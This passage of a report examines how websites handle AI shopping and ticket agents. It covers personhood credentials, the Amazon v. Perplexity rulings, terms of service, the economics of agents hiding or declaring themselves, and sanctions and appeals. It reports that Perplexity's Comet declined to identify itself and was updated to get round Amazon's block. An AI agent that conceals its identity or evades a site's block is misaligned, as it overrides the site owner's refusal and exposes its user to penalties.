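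If she loses the phone, she goes back to the office, which has to cancel the old credential before it issues another. The designers must also decide whether she keeps her old pseudonyms. If she gets new ones, the rail company will treat her as a new customer, and people could get around the company's limits by reporting a phone lost.

A credential holder could also sell the credential. The buyer would get one extra identity at each site, so someone who wanted a thousand accounts at one site would need to buy from a thousand people. That is expensive enough to discourage spam but perhaps not the resale of scarce concert tickets. Issuers can make credentials expire so that sellers have to renew them in person, but honest users would then have to do the same.

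A single issuer would have the power to exclude people from much of the web. Adler and colleagues therefore prefer several issuers, but someone who registers with three could get three credentials, which would turn a limit of one account per person into a limit of three. People with no passport or smartphone may not be able to get a credential at all.

### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass gives a weaker guarantee and is much easier to use. Its designers wanted to spare honest people from repeated CAPTCHAs, especially those who shared IP addresses through Tor and similar tools. In the original version, someone who solved one CAPTCHA received a batch of anonymous tokens and could redeem them at other sites instead of solving more. The IETF published Privacy Pass as a standard in 2024, and Apple's devices use a form of it.

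Today a service called an attester usually does the checking, for example by confirming that a request comes from a genuine phone. An issuer then signs a token without seeing it, using a method called a blind signature. The phone gives the token to the rail company, which can verify the signature. Even if the company and the issuer compared records, they couldn't match the token to the phone that asked for it.

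Losing a token does little harm, because each one works only once and the phone can get more. Resale is a bigger risk, since tokens carry no name and someone with a rack of phones could collect them in bulk to sell. Issuers can limit how many tokens each phone gets, and a site can ask for a token made for its own challenge, which prevents people from stockpiling them in advance.

The token proves only that the client passed the attester's check. A genuine phone passes whether a person or an agent is operating its browser. A site that receives a hundred tokens also can't tell whether they came from a hundred phones or one, so it can't use them to limit each person to one seat.

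### World ID

World ID is the best-known attempt to give each person exactly one credential worldwide. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the project behind it. To register, a person looks into a device called the Orb, which photographs their irises and turns the patterns into a code. If the code doesn't match anyone already registered, the system adds a key from the person's phone to its list. The phone can then prove to a site that it belongs to someone on the list, and it sends a number that stays the same for that person at that site.

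The iris check makes a lost key harder to deal with than a lost password. A person who loses their phone and has no backup can't simply register again, because the Orb would recognise them. The project has to replace the old key and be sure that it is dealing with the same person.

In 2023, journalists reported that buyers in China were paying $30 or less for World IDs registered to people in poorer countries. Sellers can't easily get another ID, because their irises are already on the list. World has since added a check that compares the user's face with a picture taken by the Orb, which makes a sold ID harder to use at sites that require the check.

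People who distrust the project have more reason to be wary of its iris scans than of a passport check, because they can't change their irises after a leak. Kenya suspended the scans in August 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered a halt in March 2024.

### Lending a credential to an agent

None of these schemes can show that a person is at the keyboard. A user who wants an agent to buy her ticket can prove that she is a person and then hand the browser to the agent, or let it use her credential directly. The proof is just as valid, and nobody has stolen or sold a credential. A face check would show that she was present at the moment of the check, but the agent could do everything before and after it.

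Adler and colleagues see a benefit in this, because an agent could use a credential to show that a real person is behind it. In the lottery for 40 cheap seats, for example, agents that submitted ten entries each nearly halved everyone else's chance of winning. If each entry needed a pseudonym from a personhood credential, the extra entries would be useless and everyone would again have an equal chance, whether they entered themselves or sent an agent.

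Lending the credential to an agent is dangerous for the user, however. If the agent uses it to flood a site, the site will ban her pseudonym, and she can't get another one there. A limited grant would be safer, such as a delegation token that refers to the credential and covers one purchase.

### When a site needs a person

A site should decide what it is trying to prevent before it chooses a test. Many sites ask whether a visitor is human when they really want to know whether the visitor will cause trouble. The rail company might sort its services like this:

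| Service | What the company needs | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Visitors who don't overload the server | A limit on requests |
| Seat hold | Few holds for each customer | A login or signed request, and a limit on holds |
| Ticket sale | Payment, and someone to contact if it goes wrong | A signed mandate or an ordinary card check |
| Draw for cheap seats | One entry for each person | A personhood credential or a verified account |
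| Survey about a journey | Answers from someone who made the journey | A ticket number, and trust |

For the first three, the company needs only good conduct, and the same limits work for people and agents. A program that makes one request a minute does no harm, while a person who holds six seats does. If the company put a CAPTCHA in front of the timetable, it would inconvenience its least able customers in order to slow down agents that may well pass, and it would give honest agents a reason to pretend to be people. (Whether an agent breaks the law by pretending is a separate matter.)

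The company needs to count the people entering the draw, but they don't need to be present. An account that the company has checked against a passport or a payment card may be enough, and most customers already have one of those. A personhood credential would be better for customers who don't want to give their name just to enter, provided the company also accepts entries from people who can't get one.

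The survey is the only service in the table that a person must complete. A ticket number shows that someone travelled, but an agent can enter that number and invent the answers. The company could pay less for each completed survey, so that inventing answers isn't worth the trouble, or interview a few passengers on the train.

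## Refusing an agent and deciding who answers for it

Once the rail company recognises an agent, it can refuse service. If the agent carries on anyway, the company has to decide whether to hold the user or the operator responsible. US courts have begun to address this question in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose browser agent, Comet, shops in users' Amazon accounts.

### Amazon sues Perplexity

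By November 2025 Amazon and Perplexity had been at odds for about a year. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025), Amazon had asked Perplexity to stop using agents in its store, and Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet.

Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its website, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) explains. Perplexity's agent, Comet, worked inside customers' password-protected accounts, and Amazon said it could not tell Comet's visits from the customers' own. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a distinctive User-Agent string would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet, but Perplexity declined to send one. Amazon then tried to block Comet by its fingerprint. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute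 raises questions over AI agent liability* reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity released an update to get round the block.

Amazon sued that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA, a site owner has to show that someone intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, or beyond what it had authorised, and obtained information. It must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

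On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order a court can make before trial if the claimant seems likely to win. She found that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access and that the users' permission did not change this. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The judge delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court then put the order on hold, so the ban never took effect.

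### Why the court held that the user accessed Amazon

On 4 August three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction. Their reasoning depended on how Comet divides its work between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers:

1. The user tells the assistant in the browser what to buy.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
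3. The servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
4. The browser on the user's computer follows the instructions and sends its own requests to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore never communicated directly with Amazon's. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They called the assistant a tool, "however advanced", and took access to mean entering a computer system. On that reading, the user had entered Amazon's computers with the tool's help, and Perplexity had not entered them. California's law defines access more broadly, but the judges held that it also concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

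Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that Perplexity likened Comet to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at a checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had compared the assistant to an efficient human shopper. The judges did not choose between the two comparisons. Amazon's is closer to what Comet does, since Safari doesn't pick the product. But the court cared about which computer accessed Amazon's computers, and in that respect Comet works like any other browser.

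The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They were concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make users criminals simply for using an AI-assisted browser. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, they also found Amazon's evidence of lasting harm weak. Part of that evidence was that the assistant might not choose the best product or price, a harm that falls mainly on the user.

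### What the court left open

The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their statement that Perplexity might still be liable in other contexts, including torts (civil wrongs such as negligence or trespass). In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. They ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win, based on the evidence so far, so a trial could end differently.

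Different facts could also change the result. Cooley notes that an operator might be the one accessing the site if it had more control over its agent or if its own servers contacted the site. The second possibility matters for many agents in use. A ticket agent that runs in a browser on the user's laptop resembles Comet. If the browser runs in the operator's data centre instead, the operator's computers send every request to the rail company, and the August ruling protects the operator much less.

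Agents that run on users' laptops now have a stronger defence against a claim of hacking than agents in data centres. An operator that wants to reduce its legal risk therefore has a reason to move its agent to the user's laptop, where sites find it harder to identify.

The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, argued that the decision created "profound uncertainty" about when an operator answers for its agent. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the association said the judges had overlooked evidence that Perplexity controlled the assistant. This criticism is reasonable, because a user who asks for batteries usually hasn't chosen which button the agent should press next; Perplexity's servers determine that. The judges would reply that choosing the button is still different from entering Amazon's computers.

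### Amazon's next attempts

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The refusal left the August decision in place.

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon proves this, it could reopen the question of access, because the ruling depended on what those servers do. The new complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

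Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that began, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, and says the agent can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. Google's agent does identify itself, so Amazon would be blocking it for some other reason.

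### Earlier cases about unwanted access

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* was Amazon's best precedent. Power Ventures ran a website that combined its users' social media accounts in one place. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could withdraw the company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords. It also held that the company broke the CFAA by continuing after a cease-and-desist letter (summarised in Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). Perplexity had also ignored a clear refusal. But the August judges observed that Power Ventures had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook, and that the earlier court had focused on authorisation and largely assumed there was access. The difference is small from a site's point of view, since both companies knew they were unwelcome and relied on their users' permission.

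In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, hiQ had collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting public data was not access "without authorization". But the lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. LinkedIn's success on contract rather than hacking may explain why Amazon changed course.

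In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered a site that gathered listings from several auction houses for shoppers to compare to stop crawling eBay. The court relied on trespass to chattels, an old tort that covers interfering with someone else's movable property. The site sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, less than 2 percent of eBay's load, but the judge reasoned that if eBay had to accept this crawler, others would follow, and together they could overwhelm its servers.

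California's Supreme Court narrowed that tort in *Intel v. Hamidi* in 2003. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent emails criticising the company to thousands of its staff and ignored its demand to stop. The court held that this was not trespass because the emails had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired their operation, and that Intel's objection to their content did not change this.

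If the rail company were in California, it might therefore have these claims against whoever was responsible for an unwelcome ticket agent:

| Claim | What the company must show | Its likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | A person entered its computers without authorisation, and it lost at least $5,000 in a year | Weak against the operator of an agent like Comet, and uncertain if the operator's own servers visit the site |
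| Breach of contract | Someone who had accepted its terms broke them | Good against a user with an account, but weaker against an operator that never accepted the terms |
| Trespass to chattels | The visits harmed its servers or threatened to | Weak against one agent that loads twelve pages, but stronger if thousands slow the site |

The actual rail company is in France, where none of these decisions binds a court.

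An older ticketing case suggests that the operator might still be held responsible for what its users do. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, cites *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007) in his comments on the Amazon decision. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software that quickly bought scarce tickets, and it relayed their requests through many IP addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories, even though the brokers operated the software. Goldman expects courts to examine closely what each operator does to help its users, and he expects inconsistent results and high legal costs.

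### What terms of service can do

A site's terms of service are a contract, so they bind only those who have accepted them. The user accepted the rail company's terms when she opened her account, but her agent's operator may not have. The company could argue that the operator induced her to break the contract, which is a tort in many places, but it would have to prove that the operator knew about the terms. Sending the operator a warning letter would help prove this.

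Uncomfortably, the August ruling makes the user a much easier target. If she is the one who accessed the site, she also broke its rules. She may not know whether her agent sent a truthful User-Agent string, and she almost certainly can't change it. Goldman worries that people would run serious legal risks unless they checked every site's permissions before an ordinary visit.

The company is unlikely to sue a customer over a €60 ticket, because its loss would be close to nothing. It is more likely to close her account, since that costs it little. She could then lose her saved tickets and railcard because of a decision her agent's operator made. It would be fairer for the company to warn her first and tell her which agent caused the problem, so that she can stop using it.

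Good terms would also distinguish between kinds of use. Many sites have for years banned "robots", which covers both a reseller's scraper and a blind traveller's assistant. The company could instead permit agents that identify themselves, forbid them to hold more than two seats, and require a mandate for purchases. It could repeat these rules in a permissions file that agents can read.

### Whether a site may refuse a user's agent

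Site owners argue that they should decide which software enters their systems because they have to deal with the damage. Amazon said in its petition for a rehearing that website owners were entitled to guard against "rogue actions" by agents and were best placed to do so (summarised in MLex, 2026). An account contains addresses, past orders and payment details, and a page can mislead an agent into misusing them. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

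Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying such apps should work openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an agent that advertises a shop's goods as part of its own service, but it fits less well when a user names the shop and sends an agent to buy one thing, as she might send a friend. Amazon also has a commercial interest. It complains that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages, though some users would consider skipping them a benefit.

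The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, defends the user's choice of tools. With Mozilla and others, it filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity, and the judges relied largely on that brief to describe how Comet works. After the ruling, EFF wrote that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully newcomers who make helpful tools. EFF regularly advises programmers who fear prosecution just for giving people a new way to use a website.

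That is a strong argument against treating an unwelcome browser as a hacking tool, since the law carries criminal penalties. It is less helpful for deciding whether a site may refuse the browser by contract or by technical means. Goldman considers this a dilemma. Amazon had clearly said what it wanted, and site owners need some power to refuse access to fend off attacks, but they will also claim more power than they need.

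Pattison and co-authors propose three principles for access: delegation, transparency and proportional restriction. For the ticket agent, delegation would mean that the user may have it do what she may do herself. The site's operator can object that it agreed to deal with her, not with software that someone else controls. A signed mandate partly meets this objection, but a malicious page could still mislead the agent, so the operator has a reason to ask for confirmation before payment.

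Transparency would require the agent to identify itself as an agent. Operators can object that sites will use the information to block their agents, as Amazon wanted to do with Comet. Users may also fear higher prices or slower service. These are good objections to transparency alone, and the reason to combine it with a limit on how sites may respond.

Under proportional restriction, the rail company would restrict an agent only as much as needed to prevent harm. It could limit seat holds if agents hoard seats, but it couldn't exclude every agent from the timetable for that reason. Deciding who judges what is proportionate is difficult. A large retailer can study each agent's conduct, while a volunteer who runs a small forum may only have time to block them all. It would be reasonable to expect more justification from a railway that is the only seller of a ticket than from a forum whose visitors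 can go elsewhere.

### When hiding pays

Suppose an operator's agents try to buy 1,000 tickets from the rail company, and the operator earns €2 for each ticket they buy. The company detects and blocks 20 percent of agents that hide. Agents that declare themselves complete every purchase if the company admits them and none if it doesn't. The operator would earn:

| | The company blocks declared agents | The company admits declared agents |
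|---|---|---|
| Agents declare themselves | €0 | €2,000 |
| Agents hide | €1,600 | €1,600 |

If the company blocks declared agents, an honest operator earns nothing and a dishonest one earns €1,600, so the block mostly removes agents willing to follow the company's rules. If the company admits declared agents, an honest operator earns €400 more than a dishonest one.

Formally admitting declared agents isn't enough if other obstacles then stop them, as a CAPTCHA stops Google's agent at the basket. If only 70 percent of declared agents complete their purchases, the operator earns €1,400 and would earn more by hiding them. In general, declaring agents earns more than hiding them when the share of declared agents that succeed is higher than the share of hidden agents that the company fails to detect, which here means more than 80 percent. With a detector that recognises only one agent in seven,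 as Cloudflare's did in the *FP-Agent* test, declared agents would have to succeed more than 86 percent of the time.

The company could also offer declared agents something hidden ones can't get, such as a timetable interface that is cheaper to use than web pages. If this saved the operator 30 cents per ticket, 700 successful purchases would be worth €1,610, just enough to make declaring the better choice despite the obstacles.

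Penalties can have the same effect. Of 1,000 hidden agents, the company catches 200. If declared agents succeed 70 percent of the time, a penalty of more than €1 for each hidden agent it catches makes hiding the worse choice:

€1,600 − (200 × penalty) < €1,400

If the company blocks all declared agents, the penalty must exceed €8 to make hiding unprofitable. Even then, the operator would earn nothing by declaring its agents, so it would stay away, and users who rely on an agent would have to find another way to buy a ticket. Penalties work best when the company also allows declared agents some access.

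Penalizing the operator is also hard. Blocking a hidden agent only prevents the sale it was attempting, which the table already includes. Withdrawing the operator's approved status doesn't hurt agents that never use it. The penalty has to come from outside, for example as damages, a fine or removal from a payment scheme. The company must first identify the operator, which takes more than detecting that a visitor is an agent.

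The company may earn more by blocking agents. Suppose it earns €5 when a customer buys a ticket in person, including €1 from hotel adverts that agents ignore. Suppose also that 90 percent of users buy in person if their agents are blocked. The company would earn €4,000 by admitting 1,000 agents, or €4,500 by blocking them if they all stayed away. But if the agents hide and 800 get through, it earns €3,200 from those and €900 from the 180 of the other 200 users who buy in person, a total of €4,100. Hiding cuts the gain from blocking from €500 to €100, before the cost of the detector.

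These numbers are invented, but they illustrate which facts matter. A site that depends on adverts and has a good detector can gain from blocking agents, while a railway that mainly wants to sell seats will often do better by admitting them and setting limits.

### Sanctions and who can use them

A site can apply the mildest sanctions by itself within seconds, while the most severe need a court or a regulator.

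| Sanction | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing an agent down | The site, or the network that carries its traffic | An operator can spread requests over many addresses |
| Blocking it | The site or the network | It also turns away customers, and hidden agents may get through |
| Refusing its key | The site, an approval list such as Cloudflare's, or a card network that lists agents' keys | It has no effect on an agent that doesn't sign |
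| Closing the user's account | The site | It punishes the user for the operator's choices |
| Suing | The site, or anyone else the agent has harmed | It is slow and expensive, and the claimant has to identify the defendant |
| Fining | A regulator or court, where a particular law allows it | Most bad conduct by agents breaks no such law |

An operator can also withdraw its own key if someone steals it.

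Fines cover only a few of the duties agents may have. EU authorities can fine a provider whose agent doesn't tell people it is an AI, and the US Federal Trade Commission can pursue someone who gets around a concert's ticket purchase limits. Neither could fine the ticket agent's operator merely for ignoring robots.txt. A railway can't fine anyone, but it can charge for an unused seat hold if the customer agreed in advance.

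To respond proportionately to an agent that holds six seats, the company could first release four of them and send a 429 response to further requests for holds, while leaving the timetable open. If the agent keeps trying, the company could contact the operator and block the running copy. It would block the whole product only if other copies did the same or the operator didn't reply. But if an attack threatens to take the site down, the company should block it immediately and investigate afterwards.

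The right sanction also depends on who was at fault. If the user told the agent to hold six seats, a limit on her account is appropriate. If she asked for one and the software held six, the operator should repair the software and bear any penalty. A mandate or an instruction log can show which happened, as in a disputed purchase. The August ruling decided who accessed a computer, so a court could still hold an operator liable in tort for a fault in its agent.

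### Appealing against a block

There is no common procedure for an agent or user that a site has blocked by mistake. Cloudflare offers support to operators it has rejected, but this doesn't help an operator that an individual site has refused, or a user who doesn't know which company made the decision.

A workable appeal for the ticket agent might go as follows:

1. The rail company gives a reason for the refusal, a reference number and a contact address. A bare 403 tells the agent only that it may not proceed. Amazon's message to Muse users at least named the rule it was enforcing.
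2. The agent stops and passes this on to the user. It doesn't change its User-Agent string and try again, which would turn a mistake into evasion.
3. The operator sends the company the time of the visit, the agent's identifier and its record of what the agent did. If the agent signed its requests, the company can match them to its own logs.
4. An employee compares the two records, and either lifts the block or explains which rule the agent broke.
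5. Meanwhile the user can buy the ticket herself, online or by phone, at the fare that was available when the company blocked her agent.

The last step matters most to her because the train leaves on Friday whether or not the appeal has been decided. This step also costs the company little, since the company can cap the number of fares it honours this way.

The user and the operator need separate ways to complain. The user is a customer and can complain about a closed account, but she doesn't have the technical records. The operator has those records but may have no contract with the company and no right to a reply. A person whom a detector has mistaken for an agent has neither a signature nor an operator, so the company should let them confirm their account another way.

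If a network blocked the agent, the rail company may not know. The company can usually make an exception for its own site, but only the network can correct an error that affects thousands of sites. A wrong entry on a widely used list does far more harm than one rail company's mistake, so whoever keeps the list has a stronger duty to give reasons and respond quickly.

A blocked operator can also go to court. hiQ did this after LinkedIn tried to shut it out, and an injunction protected its access for several years, but it still ended up owing $500,000. Few operators could afford such a case, and no user would bring one over a train ticket, so the procedures that sites and networks set up themselves will settle nearly all of these disputes.
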